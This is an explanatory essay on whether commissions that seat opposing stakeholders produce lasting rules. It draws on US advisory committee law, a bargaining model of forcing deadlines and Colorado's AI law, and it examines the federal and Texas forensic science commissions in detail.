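# Can commissions of opposing stakeholders produce lasting AI rules? What past ones achieved

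## What a commission of opponents is and how its advice becomes a rule

An adversarial stakeholder commission is a temporary or standing body whose seats go to groups with opposed interests, and whose members have to agree on recommendations or rules. It might seat prosecutors with defence lawyers, police chiefs with civil liberties groups, or technology companies with consumer advocates. Governments have tried this arrangement in forensic science, police surveillance and, over the past decade, artificial intelligence. They hope that a rule both sides helped to write will face less opposition afterwards. Some of these commissions have led to statutes that still apply. Others ended without an agreed text, or with a report that nobody in power acted on.

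The Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a small US body, is a clear example of a commission of opponents. Its statute, reproduced in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), a guide to the US law on advisory bodies, provides for nine voting members: three health professionals, three members of the public and three lawyers. At least two of the public members must be legal representatives of children who suffered a vaccine-related injury or death. One lawyer must specialise in representing such victims, and another in representing vaccine manufacturers. Four federal health officials attend without a vote.

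An expert panel can look like a commission of opponents, but its members are chosen for their expertise rather than to represent competing interests. The Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee, for example, advises the US Geological Survey, whose director picks up to ten outsiders solely on their professional records. Under US ethics rules, an expert usually joins as a "special government employee", who must give the government independent judgment and disclose financial interests. A "representative" speaks for an industry, a union or a campaign group, and agencies skip the conflict-of-interest review because representatives are appointed to speak for those interests.

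Most commissions of opponents can only give advice. The National Commission on Forensic Science, for example, made recommendations that the US Attorney General could decline. By contrast, a legislative committee, such as the US Senate's Finance Committee, consists of elected politicians who can send a bill to the full chamber. A regulator, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, writes rules that bind companies and punishes those who break them.

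Much of the evidence on how to design commissions of opponents comes from a related type, the congressional commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026) lists 174 of these temporary advisory bodies, created between 1989 and 2025. Party leaders in Congress usually choose the members, so the opponents are often Democrats and Republicans rather than, say, banks and borrowers, but the procedural problems are much the same.

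### From mandate to lasting rule

A commission's advice goes through nine steps to become a lasting rule, and it can fail at any of them. The steps are mandate, appointments, access to information, drafting, the vote, the addressee's reply, enactment, implementation and survival. The addressee is the official, agency or legislature that must act before a recommendation has any effect.

A legislature can create a commission and define its task by statute, a president by executive order, and an agency head under existing powers. This choice determines who can close the commission later. A president can rescind an executive order alone, but ending a commission that has a permanent statute requires new legislation. In 2019 an executive order required US agencies to close at least a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion. A new president revoked the order in January 2021.

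When a commission's final report is due on a fixed calendar date, time spent appointing members and setting up reduces the time left to deliberate. Straus (2022), in *Designing Congressional Commissions*, found that Congress had allowed between 15 days and 18 months for naming members, and estimated that naming them, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more. An official who dislikes a commission can therefore harm it just by filling its seats late.

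A commission also needs facts. Statutes commonly require federal agencies to answer its requests, but seldom penalize them for refusing. Straus identified only twelve congressional commissions since 1989 with subpoena power, the legal power to compel evidence. Lacking this power hurts a commission most when one side holds the relevant information, as companies do about their own software. When Congress gave the power to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009, it guarded against one-sided use by requiring at least one member appointed by the minority party to agree to each subpoena.

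The commission then drafts its advice as either broad principles or finished statutory text. Opponents find principles much easier to sign. Finished text exposes their disagreements, but it leaves the legislature less to reopen. Congress has sometimes required such text. For example, the commission that studied a national women's history museum had to submit a legislative plan with its report.

A voting threshold can block a text that most members support. Congress allowed the National Bipartisan Commission on the Future of Medicare, which studied the public health insurance programme for older Americans, to make a recommendation only if at least 11 of its 17 members approved it. In March 1999 the leading plan got ten votes, and the commission closed without a formal recommendation.

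After a commission votes to adopt a text, the text goes to the officials it was written for, who may do nothing with it. Congress usually has no duty to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service, and critics complain that decision-makers mostly ignore commissions. When a presidential committee issues a public report, US law requires only that the president tell Congress what action will follow or why none will. This requirement doesn't cover reports from other federal advisory committees.

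A commission's advice usually comes to nothing if Congress does not act, and military base closures are the main exception. Five times between 1988 and 2005, Congress agreed in advance that a commission's list of bases to close would take effect once the president approved it, unless Congress enacted a resolution rejecting the whole list. A legislator could not save one base by striking it from the list.

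Enactment is the point at which a recommendation becomes a statute, regulation or binding order. In US negotiated rulemaking, an agency drafts a regulation with the groups the regulation would affect before opening it to the usual public comment. This gives an agreement a more direct route to becoming a rule, because the agency that would issue the rule takes part in the negotiations.

An enacted rule still needs a start date, a budget and officials to apply it, and opponents can ask a court to block it. A later majority can repeal it, narrow it or stop funding its enforcement. A disbanded commission cannot defend its work, so the rule's survival depends on whether the groups that signed the deal still think it is worth defending.

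### The main design choices

Whoever appoints the members largely decides whether they are real opponents. An agency head filling "the consumer seat" can pick a mild critic. A statute can prevent this by describing the seat closely, as the vaccine statute does, or by letting named organisations choose their own delegates, who are also better placed to commit their organisations to the result. US law requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the views they represent, which leaves much room for judgment. In negotiated rulemaking, groups that feel left out must get a chance to apply for a seat, but the agency can turn them down, according to *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a summary by ACUS, the federal agency that studies administrative procedure.

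Whether to meet in public is a harder choice. *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (Mansbridge and Martin 2013), a report by a task force of political scientists, favours privacy for the bargaining itself. In private, negotiators can explore a concession without their own supporters attacking them for it, and studies of legislative transcripts found more expressions of mutual understanding in closed sessions than in public ones. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues accept that closed meetings may violate democratic principles, and set out criteria for judging when they are acceptable. The political scientist Sarah Binder, in *The Limits of Legislative Transparency*, resists the stronger claim that openness causes gridlock. She treats secrecy as one of several tools that can improve the odds of a deal.

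In the US, federal advisory committees must announce their meetings at least 15 days ahead and normally admit the public. These rules do not cover subcommittees that report only to the parent committee, or meetings held solely to draft position papers. Opponents can therefore negotiate in a small private group and then vote in public.

A commission's voting rule determines how many opponents a majority must win over. In a hypothetical commission with four seats for industry, four for consumer groups and a neutral chair, a simple majority is five votes, so one side plus the chair can win, and the losers will take their case to the legislature. A two-thirds rule requires six votes, so at least one opponent must agree. Unanimity gives every member a veto. The US Code, as published on govinfo, makes unanimity among the interests represented the default for negotiated rulemaking, but lets the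 committee agree on a looser standard. According to Straus, a high threshold can give a report wider support in Congress, but it can also push members toward vague statements that nobody objects to, or leave the most important topics without any recommendation.

A body can also be advisory or have binding power. Members of an advisory body can sign a compromise at little risk, because they can still lobby against it later. If the body has binding power, each vote matters more, so people fight harder over who is appointed.

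Members of a body that writes one report and disbands have little reason to protect their reputations with each other, whereas members of a standing body will meet again. Mansbridge and Martin count repeated contact among the conditions for agreement, because negotiators who bluff or cheat suffer for it in the next round. A weakness of standing bodies is that someone has to keep renewing them. Most US federal advisory committees end after two years unless they are renewed. Such an end date, called a sunset, can also apply to a rule. It can make a sceptical legislature more willing to approve the rule, since the legislature will get to reconsider it, but the rule's supporters then have to win again.

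### The no-deal outcome and the forcing deadline

These choices matter little if one side does better by walking away. The no-deal outcome is what each side gets if the talks fail, and a sensible negotiator compares every offer with it. A forcing deadline is a date when something at least one side wants to avoid will happen unless the sides agree first.

Suppose technology companies and consumer groups are negotiating over a law on hiring software, and each side scores the possible results from 0 to 10. In this invented example, the companies give no law a 10 and a strict law a 0, the consumer groups do the reverse, and both give a compromise a 6. The compromise scores above 5 for both because each side gave way on points that mattered more to the other. The companies agreed to tell rejected applicants that software had assessed them, which costs little, and the consumer groups dropped a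 demand for yearly paperwork that few people would read.

| If the talks fail | Companies expect | Consumer groups expect | Who prefers the compromise (6 each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no law | 10 | 0 | Consumer groups only |
| The strict law is certain to apply | 0 | 10 | Companies only |
| The strict law has an even chance of applying | 5 | 5 | Both |

With no law and no deadline, the companies refuse. If the legislature has already passed the strict law, and it will take effect on a set date unless a new text replaces it, the companies want the compromise. But the consumer groups then have no reason to sign, because they can get 10 by waiting. A certain deadline therefore only moves the veto from the companies to the consumer groups.

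Agreement becomes possible when both sides are unsure whether the strict law will take effect, since a court might strike it down or the legislature might repeal it. Let *p* be the probability that it really applies. The companies expect 10 × (1 − *p*) from failure, so they prefer the compromise, worth 6 points to each side, when *p* is above 0.4. The groups expect 10 × *p*, so they prefer it when *p* is below 0.6. Both sign only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the uncertainty itself takes 2 points from each side through legal fees and wasted preparation, that range widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. Mansbridge and Martin call a deadline whose consequence all the parties want to avoid a "penalty default". The condition has to cover all the parties because outside the range one side prefers failure to the compromise. Colorado had a forcing deadline of this general kind in June 2026, when its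 strict AI law of 2024 was due to take effect, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

The example also shows how a good deadline can fail. Mansbridge and Martin describe a "self-serving bias" that leads negotiators to overrate their own chances. If the true value of *p* is 0.5 but the companies believe it is 0.3 and the groups believe it is 0.7, each side expects to get 7 if the talks fail, and both refuse a deal that would have helped them. Neutral experts whom both sides trust can narrow the gap between their estimates. A deadline can also fail if the companies expect the legislature to postpone it, because *p* then falls and they stop bargaining.

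*Racing the clock* (Farber, 2017) concludes that, in practice, deadlines often bring only modest gains in speed, and can lower the quality of decisions or invite brinkmanship. Politicians also judge outcomes by their effect on the next election, which the table leaves out. During the fight over President Clinton's health reform, Republican strategists decided that killing the bill would serve them best with voters, and urged legislators to reject any bipartisan alternative too. Even if a commission settles every difference between industry and its critics, legislators may still reject its proposal because they expect that to help them with voters.

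### A yardstick for results

Commissions like to count the recommendations they issue. Five tests, applied to each recommendation separately, tell more:

1. *Recommended*: the commission adopted the text under its own voting rule.
2. *Accepted*: the addressee publicly agreed to act on it, in whole or in part.
3. *Enacted*: it became a statute, regulation or binding order.
4. *In force*: its start date has passed and the rule applies.
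5. *Durable*: it took effect and then survived a change of those in power or a serious attempt to repeal it.

The order is not rigid, since a legislature can enact a proposal that no official formally accepted. A high score does not prove that the commission caused the rule, which might have passed anyway. A lasting rule is also not necessarily a good one. Mansbridge and Martin warn that deals can harm people who were not represented in the negotiations, and a rule may last for decades because it requires very little of anyone.

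Most AI rules are too young to pass the fifth test. The law that Colorado's governor signed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI act will not take effect until 1 January 2027, and a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it further, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). As of December 2026, the new law has reached only the third test, and the 2024 act never got further than that.

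## The National Commission on Forensic Science, 2013–2017

The National Commission on Forensic Science closed in April 2017, long enough ago for all five tests to apply to its work. It advised the US Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department, on how crime laboratories and courts should handle evidence such as fingerprints, bullets and DNA. Its members included prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, laboratory directors, judges and scientists from outside the field.

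### Why the Justice Department set it up

In 2009 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The committee concluded that nuclear DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to link a sample to a particular person consistently and with high certainty. Examiners who compared bite marks, hairs or tool marks relied heavily on their own judgment, and few studies had measured how often they were wrong. The committee asked Congress to create an independent national institute outside the Justice Department to oversee the field, but Congress did not do so.

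David Waxse, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas, described a case involving weak fingerprint evidence, according to a transcript from the National Commission on Forensic Science (2017). A fingerprint scan had matched a man who had lived in Kansas for 30 years to a fugitive wanted on a 1972 Texas warrant. The examiner who testified had learned fingerprint comparison from a correspondence course, could not remember who ran it, and knew of no research behind her method. Neither lawyer asked her any questions. The man agreed to go to Texas, where the prosecutor looked at the evidence and dropped the charges within a day.

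In 2013 the Justice Department signed an agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, that created the commission to advise on policy and a separate network of committees to develop technical standards for laboratories. The commission's charter ran for two years from 23 April 2013, and Attorney General Eric Holder renewed it once, according to a blog post on forensic science and law, *The Justice Department's Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017). Members first met on 3 February 2014, more than nine months into the first two-year term. Texas had established its own forensic commission by statute, but the national one had only a charter, so an attorney general could end it by declining to renew it.

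### Who sat on it and how it voted

The department and NIST chose the members and each supplied a co-chair, so the department had a large say in who would advise it. *Reflecting Back—Looking Toward the Future* (2017), the commission's final report, put the membership at 40. About 30 members voted on advice to the Attorney General. The rest, who held seats because of their government posts, voted only on internal business.

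The commission included people from opposing sides of criminal cases. Peter Neufeld co-directed the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, and Julia Leighton had been general counsel of the public defender's office in Washington, DC. Ted Hunt was chief trial attorney for the Kansas City prosecutor. Other members included a sheriff, an FBI scientist, a victims' advocate, several judges, and researchers such as the physicist S. James Gates, who had no career stake in forensic science.

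Seven subcommittees, which also included outsiders, wrote the drafts. The commission posted each draft for 30 days of public comment and then debated it at an open meeting. It received more than 600 written comments on 45 drafts. More than 90 of those comments were about one proposal, on accrediting laboratories that handle digital evidence.

The commission needed two-thirds of the votes to adopt a text, so if 30 members voted, 11 could block it by voting no or abstaining. Most adopted texts passed easily, according to the January 2017 minutes of the National Commission on Forensic Science (2017). A proposal for a model state law on death investigations, for example, got 28 votes in favour, none against and three abstentions. These margins overstate how much the members agreed, because drafts in trouble usually went back to a subcommittee without a vote. Nelson Santos, the vice-chair from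 the Drug Enforcement Administration, could not remember the commission voting a text down before its last meeting.

### How the Attorney General answered

By January 2017 the commission had adopted 43 texts. Of these, 23 were statements of views, which contained no specific requests to the Attorney General. In one, the members proposed that analysts see only the information their task requires. An analyst comparing fingerprints, for instance, does not need to know that the suspect has confessed.

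The other 20 were recommendations, each asking the Attorney General for a specific action. An appendix by the National Commission on Forensic Science lists all 20 with the replies. Fourteen had a reply by March 2017, and six had none. The replies differed greatly in force:

| Reply by March 2017 | Number | What the recommendations were about |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the department's own laboratories or prosecutors | 6 | Accreditation of laboratories; investigation of errors; a code of professional responsibility; publication of quality documents; the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty"; pretrial discovery |
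| Referral, study or expression of support | 8 | A national survey of forensic services; research fellowships; accreditation of death investigation offices; certification of death investigators; links between fingerprint databases; a network for medical examiners; a disaster call centre; a training curriculum |
| None | 6 | Evaluation of forensic methods by NIST; a national office for death investigation; a model state law on death investigation; proficiency tests; accreditation for digital evidence; case records and reports |

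The six instructions come closest to being enacted, since department staff had to follow them, but most were narrower than the commission's request. The members wanted every forensic laboratory in the country to be accredited, meaning that an outside body inspects its procedures. In November 2015 the department required this of its own laboratories, except those handling digital evidence. It told its prosecutors to use accredited laboratories "when practicable" and said it would use grants to encourage the rest. Andrew Goldsmith, a senior department official, told the commission in 2017 that more laboratories than ever were seeking accreditation as a result, but he gave no figures.

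The commission's code of professional responsibility required laboratories to make reasonable efforts to tell victims and defendants about errors that affected an earlier report or testimony. The Justice Department adopted a code for its own laboratories in September 2016 but included only part of that duty. Nobody settled how to enforce the code, or whether it could apply to state and local laboratories, which do most of the country's forensic work.

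Some of the eight weaker replies led to results. The commission had asked for every death investigation office to be accredited by 2020. The department runs no such offices, so it passed the request to the White House science office, which convened a working group. The group published a report in December 2016, and a month later the department opened the first federal grant programme dedicated to medical examiners and coroners. Other replies produced no results before the commission ended. In 2014 the department adopted the proposal for a national survey within two weeks, but the survey was still unfinished in March 2017. When the commission asked it to build an electronic network for medical examiners by 2017, the department replied that communication among them was critical and that it was willing to work with other agencies.

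The timing of the recommendations explains the department's failure to reply better than their subject matter does. The department replied to all 14 recommendations adopted up to June 2016 and to none of the six adopted from September 2016 onward. In December 2015 it had promised to answer within two meetings whenever possible, and it kept that promise until the change of president. In April 2017 Goldsmith said that four replies were overdue because the Senate had not yet confirmed a deputy attorney general. Twelve of the 20 recommendations dated from 2016 or January 2017, so the commission's slow start in 2013 contributed to the number left unanswered.

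### "Reasonable scientific certainty"

In many US courtrooms, lawyers ask an expert whether an opinion holds "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". A juror may think this is a scientific measure, but scientists have no such measure. Gates doubted that the expression existed in any other part of science.

In March 2016 the commission recommended that the Attorney General stop department employees from using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty", including versions that replaced "scientific" with the name of a forensic discipline. In September the department told its laboratories to check that examiners were not using such expressions in reports or testimony, and told prosecutors to avoid them unless a judge or the law required otherwise. This was nearly everything the commission had asked for. It probably helped that the change made little difference to prosecutors, since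 an examiner could still testify to the same match in other words.

The instruction did not cover experts called by the defence. At the last meeting Gregory Motta, standing in for the member from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked whether defence lawyers would make their own experts drop the phrase. Motta argued that if it misleads a jury, it does so whichever side's expert uses it. Vanessa Antoun of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) knew of no plan for a formal policy. Leighton said one would be hard to adopt because a defence lawyer owes a duty to each client, and so cannot "unilaterally disarm" in a court that lets everyone use the phrase. Leighton was instead training lawyers to ask judges to apply the recommendation to both sides.

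The two sides were therefore unequal in what they could deliver, because the Attorney General can give orders to federal prosecutors but no association has that authority over defence lawyers. A commission that seats a movement of independent members opposite a single large organisation will have the same problem.

### Pretrial discovery

Discovery is the exchange of evidence before a trial. In federal civil lawsuits, an expert witness must generally provide a detailed written report, and the other side can question the expert under oath before trial. At the time, federal prosecutors had to give defendants only a summary of the expert's opinions, the reasons for them and the expert's qualifications. Defence lawyers could not question the expert until the trial.

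Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, co-chaired the subcommittee that proposed in October 2014 to bring criminal cases close to the civil standard. On 27 January 2015 the department told Rakoff by telephone that the subject was outside the commission's scope, and he resigned. The blog post *A bump in road for national commission* (2015) reproduces part of his resignation letter, in which he accused the department of placing "strategic advantage over a search for the truth". The department's position was hard to defend, because the commission's duties under its charter included developing guidance on the intersection of forensic science and the courtroom.

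The department gave way within two days. Sally Yates, the acting deputy attorney general, spoke to Rakoff and agreed to receive the proposal, but warned that the department might still reject it (Ax, 2015, *After quitting in protest, prominent U.S. judge rejoins DOJ commission*, Reuters). Rakoff then rejoined. Yates said she had not known that members had been working openly on the plan for nearly a year, according to Techdirt's *Judge Resigns From Forensic Science Committee*. Rakoff's leverage came from publicity rather than any formal power over the department's decision, and a less prominent member might not have had it.

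The commission adopted the recommendation in June 2016, with 78% in favour and 18% against. *Conference Call* (Shapiro, 2018), a chain of Justice Department emails, includes the full text as an attachment. Under the recommendation, prosecutors would give the defence a report before trial with all the expert's opinions, the reasons for them, and the supporting data and exhibits. It would also list the expert's publications from the previous ten years, testimony from the previous four, and fee. The defence would also see the expert's whole case file, to make up for not being able to question the expert before trial.

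The members argued that the three traditional grounds for narrow discovery in criminal cases do not fit forensic evidence. Courts had said that narrow discovery discourages perjury, but advance disclosure gives little scope for distorting a laboratory result. Courts had also said that it protects witnesses from intimidation, but many federal experts are government employees, and the members knew of no evidence that intimidation of experts was a major problem. The third ground was that defendants can refuse to give anything in return because of their right to silence, but the Supreme Court has allowed rules that make defendants reveal, before trial, evidence they plan to use anyway. To address concerns about one-sidedness, the commission let prosecutors make the extra disclosures conditional on the defence doing the same.

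Yates, by then deputy attorney general, issued guidance to prosecutors on 5 January 2017, fifteen days before the change of president. She told them to provide broader discovery of forensic evidence than the law required. A department team had written the guidance over the previous year, and Victor Weedn, the department's forensic adviser, said the commission had prompted the review. Goldsmith promised to include the guidance in that year's mandatory training for about 6,000 prosecutors.

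Under a footnote, however, the guidance gave defendants no rights they could enforce in court. In *Pre-Trial Expert Discovery*, a July 2017 letter to a member of the committee that drafts the federal criminal rules, Rakoff (2017) complained that the guidance lacked the force of law. Senior officials had admitted to him that practice varied widely between prosecutors' offices, and even between individual prosecutors.

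### The last meeting

Support for the commission had weakened among its own members before the new administration acted. In January 2017 they voted on whether their final report should include a sentence saying that the commission should continue in its current form. The vote was 16 to 15 in favor with seven abstentions, short of the simple majority required for internal business. Some of those who voted no may have wanted a different commission rather than none.

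Costakes (2017), in *Department of Justice to End National Commission on Forensic Science*, reported for the Innocence Project that six of the research scientists had written to the new Attorney General, Jeff Sessions, asking for renewal. On 10 April, Goldsmith opened the thirteenth meeting by announcing that the charter would lapse. A subcommittee of the department's task force on crime would take over the planning, with input from a senior forensic adviser and the public. Goldsmith cited the new administration's priorities, above all reducing violent crime.

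Later that day two drafts failed, although both were only statements of views that would have bound nobody, according to the minutes of the National Commission on Forensic Science (2017). The first, on what a forensic report and case file should contain, got 18 votes to 11, with one abstention, two short of the 20 it needed. Ten of the 11 opponents worked for police forces, prosecutors, federal law enforcement agencies, a crime laboratory or a medical examiner's office. The second, on how experts should describe the statistical strength of their evidence, lost by 14 votes to 15 after a victims' advocate, a state judge and two more laboratory officials joined the opposition.

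The approaching end date did not push members towards a deal, because the charter would lapse whether or not they agreed, and those who disliked the drafts lost nothing by voting no. In January the commission had sent an earlier version of the text on reports back for more work, but the April meeting was the last, so it could not do so again.

### The argument over closing it

The National District Attorneys Association, which represents state and local prosecutors, welcomed the closure. Its members complained that the commission had often ignored their concerns and had grown unwieldy, an Associated Press story carried by PBS reported. They also called it a "think tank" with little to show for its work, according to Criminal Legal News' *Trump Administration Kills Obama's Forensic Evidence Reliability Reform Efforts*. At the last meeting, William Fitzpatrick, the association's chairman, made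 the more principled argument that lawyers have a conflict of interest if they help decide which laboratory standards are acceptable and then rely on those decisions in court. He wanted practising forensic scientists to fill the seats and lawyers to act only as advisers. On this view, a commission should not set rules on discovery or testimony by majority vote. Fitzpatrick also proposed an Office of Forensic Science inside the Justice Department.

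NACDL wanted the commission, or something like it, to continue. Antoun told the members that most lawyers and judges lack the training to evaluate forensic evidence, and that putting all the work under law enforcement would hide the reasoning from the people who need to check it. Paul Giannelli, a law professor on the commission and a former prosecutor, said that examiners in the pattern-matching fields had corrected their errors only when outsiders forced them to. Fitzpatrick disputed this, pointing to committees of prosecutors in 30 states that review wrongful convictions. Gerald LaPorte, a Justice Department official on the commission, objected that "bashing" law enforcement had divided the field.

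Despite their tone, both sides agreed that lawyers should not decide whether a method works. Giannelli was willing to take the lawyers off such bodies, and Neufeld described lawyers, himself included, as scientifically illiterate. The sides disagreed over which scientists should decide: Fitzpatrick trusted the people who practise forensic science, while Giannelli, Gates and Neufeld wanted researchers with no stake in the results. This mattered in practice, because Fitzpatrick told the meeting that bite mark comparison was reliable science, and Giannelli, who had trained in it 47 years earlier, said that no research supported it.

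The "think tank" charge is about half right. The commission's work led to six sets of instructions to federal staff in three years, which is more than a think tank usually achieves, but most of its texts changed no rule. In Physics Today's *US government ends forensic science commission* (2017), Dean Gialamas, a laboratory official on the commission, praised the contact between the two sides but called the commission "only an advisory body" and wanted a successor with "teeth".

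### What lasted

An attorney general can withdraw a memo at will, but the department's internal instructions have proved more durable than that suggests. The guidance on discovery later became part of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. Department officials said the commission's recommendation had prompted that guidance, so the commission deserves most of the credit for it. The code of professional responsibility is a weakened version of a commission text and still applies only to federal laboratories.

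By 2017 the department had spent about 18 months drafting standard wording for expert testimony in each forensic field, with the commission commenting on the work. At the last meeting Neufeld asked whether the project was now frozen, and a department lawyer would say only that it was under review. From 2018 the department published the standards field by field. They bar examiners from claiming a zero error rate, and from using "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires it. The project was the department's own, but the ban on the phrase repeats the commission's recommendation almost exactly. The standards stayed in place after the presidency changed hands in 2021.

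The Attorney General never replied to the commission's recommendation that NIST evaluate forensic methods, but NIST did some of the work. In 2022 it published a draft review concluding that bite mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation, which supports Giannelli's view over Fitzpatrick's. The commission shares the credit with the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of White House science advisers, which asked NIST for similar studies in 2016.

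The commission's link to the federal rules of evidence is weaker still. Since December 2023, Rule 702 has stated explicitly that whoever offers an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's tests of reliability. The official note to the amendment advises forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty, or of "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", when their method is subjective. This matches the commission's advice, but the judges and lawyers who draft the evidence rules had been studying forensic testimony since a 2017 symposium, and the amendment also covers civil cases that the commission never considered.

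The clearest lasting change is in criminal procedure. Federal court rules go through committees of judges and lawyers and then the Supreme Court, and take effect unless Congress intervenes, so no attorney general can withdraw one. In his 2017 letter, Rakoff asked for an amendment to Criminal Rule 16 and attached the commission's recommendation. Judge Paul Grimm, who had spoken at the symposium, sent a proposal on the same subject that December (U.S. Courts, *Proposed revision to Fed. R. Crim. P. 16 regarding expert disclosures*, 2017). The papers for the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules' *Rule 16 Mini-Conference* (2019) include a third suggestion, from Carter Harrison. By October 2018, Hunt, who had voted against both of the commission's last drafts, was the department's senior adviser on forensic science. That month, Hunt and other officials explained the department's disclosure practice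 to the Advisory Committee on Criminal Rules (2018).

The amended rule took effect in December 2022. According to Battaglia's *Changing Tide in Expert Witness Procedures in Criminal Cases* (2022), it calls for the expert's opinions and the reasons for them, ten years of publications and four years of testimony, usually over the expert's signature, and a court can exclude evidence that a party failed to disclose. It leaves out the expert's fee, which the commission had wanted. The rule's resemblance to the commission's list is weak evidence of influence, because the commission had copied its list from the civil rules and the drafters could have done the same independently. Rakoff's letter is better evidence, and it documents the commission as one of several sources. The amendment also binds the defence, which the department's guidance could not do. Defence lawyers who request these disclosures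 must now make the same ones.

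## The Texas Forensic Science Commission since 2005

The Texas Forensic Science Commission was created by statute in 2005, eight years before the federal commission, and has outlasted it. It started as a small panel that investigated complaints about crime laboratories. It now also accredits the laboratories and licenses their analysts.

### Nine seats and two lists of names

Texas legislators created the commission in 2005 after the discovery of serious failures in how the Houston police laboratory handled, stored and tested evidence. DNA tests were also freeing wrongly convicted prisoners. By the end of 2011 Texas had 45 DNA exonerations, and an estimated 21 of them involved unvalidated or improper forensic science at trial, according to the commission's *Annual Report FY2011*.

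A Senate bill to create the commission died in a House committee in 2005. Senator Juan Hinojosa then added the commission to a House bill on criminal justice. The House rejected the change at first, but negotiators from the two chambers kept it in. Governor Rick Perry signed the bill, which provided no funding, in June 2005. The commission received its first funds in 2007 and hired its first employee in 2008.

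The statute gives the commission nine seats. Seven go to scientists, two of them forensic experts and five from named Texas universities. The governor must fill the other two with a prosecutor chosen from ten names submitted by the Texas District and County Attorneys Association and a defence lawyer chosen from ten names submitted by the Texas Criminal Defense Lawyers Association.

This method prevents the governor from filling the defence seat with a lawyer whom other defence lawyers do not trust. It also gives the two lawyers' concessions more weight. When a prosecutor from the association's own list agrees that a forensic method is unreliable, other prosecutors can't easily dismiss that as a political appointee's opinion. But ten names leave a governor plenty of choice, and the associations have no say over who chairs the commission or when a member must leave.

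The two lawyers also cannot win or block a vote on their own, because the commission decides by majority and scientists hold seven seats. This arrangement is close to what William Fitzpatrick of the national prosecutors' association later wanted for the federal commission, since several of the Texas scientists were practitioners. In 2012 the practitioners included two serving chief medical examiners and the director of a regional crime laboratory.

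### The Willingham case

In December 1991 a house fire in Corsicana killed Cameron Todd Willingham's three young daughters. Local investigators and the State Fire Marshal's Office concluded that it was arson. A jury convicted Willingham of murder, and Texas executed him in February 2004. Shortly before the execution, Governor Rick Perry received a report from the fire scientist Gerald Hurst explaining that the investigators had relied on discredited techniques, according to Clarke's Prison Legal News article *Texas Controversy*.

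The Innocence Project brought the case to the commission, which voted in 2008 to investigate. The commission hired a fire expert, Craig Beyler, who reported in August 2009 that one investigator's methods were "characteristic of mystics or psychics". It scheduled a public hearing on his report for 2 October.

On 30 September Perry replaced three members, including the chair, the defence lawyer Sam Bassett. Their terms had run out, which Perry cited in calling the change "business as usual". But Bassett said Perry's lawyers had twice called him to meetings and had told him at one that they disliked the direction of the inquiry. The new chair, district attorney John Bradley, cancelled the hearing and gave the case to a subcommittee small enough to meet in private. Bradley also argued in an unsigned memo that the commission had no power over evidence from outside an accredited laboratory. The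 state had only begun accrediting laboratories in 2003, so this would have excluded the Willingham case.

The nomination rule did not prevent any of this. The law still required Perry to take the new lawyers from the associations' lists, but he could choose among ten prosecutors and he alone chose the chair. The inquiry survived partly because Perry did not control every seat, as the lieutenant governor appointed three members at that time and the attorney general two. In July 2010 the members rejected Bradley's limits on their jurisdiction, and Bradley himself ended up voting against the limits. That September, Clarke writes, Sarah Kerrigan, appointed by the attorney general, and Garry Adams, appointed by the lieutenant governor, reportedly resisted an attempt to end the inquiry.

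The attorney general, Greg Abbott, was more receptive to Bradley's legal argument when the commission asked for his opinion. In July 2011 Abbott concluded that the commission could not evaluate evidence tested or offered in court before September 2005, and could investigate only laboratories accredited at the time of the analysis. Hinojosa and another senator, Rodney Ellis, replied that they had meant to give it broad authority, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Texas Forensics* (2011). The commission had already published a report in April that described how arson science had changed and recommended better training for investigators. It closed the case in October without deciding whether anyone had been negligent, the Death Penalty Information Center reported.

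The dispute slowed the commission's other work. The commission issued no investigative reports until 2011, and in the 2010 fiscal year it spent about $70,000 of its $250,000 budget, less than it had spent the year before. Some of the delay was due to a lack of staff, as the commission had only one employee until December 2010, when it voted to hire a general counsel.

The recovery began when Bradley left in 2011. The Texas Senate, which must confirm a governor's appointees, had never confirmed him, and KUT, a public radio station in Austin, had reported speculation that it would reject him. Nizam Peerwani, a medical examiner, became chair. The State Fire Marshal's office had earlier stood by its finding that Willingham set the fire, but in July 2012 a new marshal, Chris Connealy, presented a plan to carry out all the arson recommendations (Texas Forensic Science Commission, 2012). The commission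 had no power to compel the change, so the recommendations met the second test, acceptance, by persuasion alone. The Innocence Project of Texas, meanwhile, was reviewing old arson cases and had found about 25 that deserved a closer look.

### How its powers grew

A bill to settle the commission's jurisdiction passed the Senate unanimously in 2011, but the House ran out of time to consider it. In 2013 Hinojosa, a Democrat, and Joan Huffman, a Republican, tried again, and the legislature passed their bill unanimously, according to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Second Annual Report* (2013). The commission could now examine unaccredited methods and laboratories and open an inquiry without a complaint. The legislature also doubled the commission's budget to $500,000 a year.

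The same law gave the governor all nine appointments, subject to Senate confirmation. This removed a safeguard, because other officials had appointed the two members who resisted closing the Willingham inquiry. Confirmation is a weaker check because the Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so a new appointee can serve for many months before the Senate votes. Bradley had cancelled a hearing and run the commission for well over a year by the time the Senate could act.

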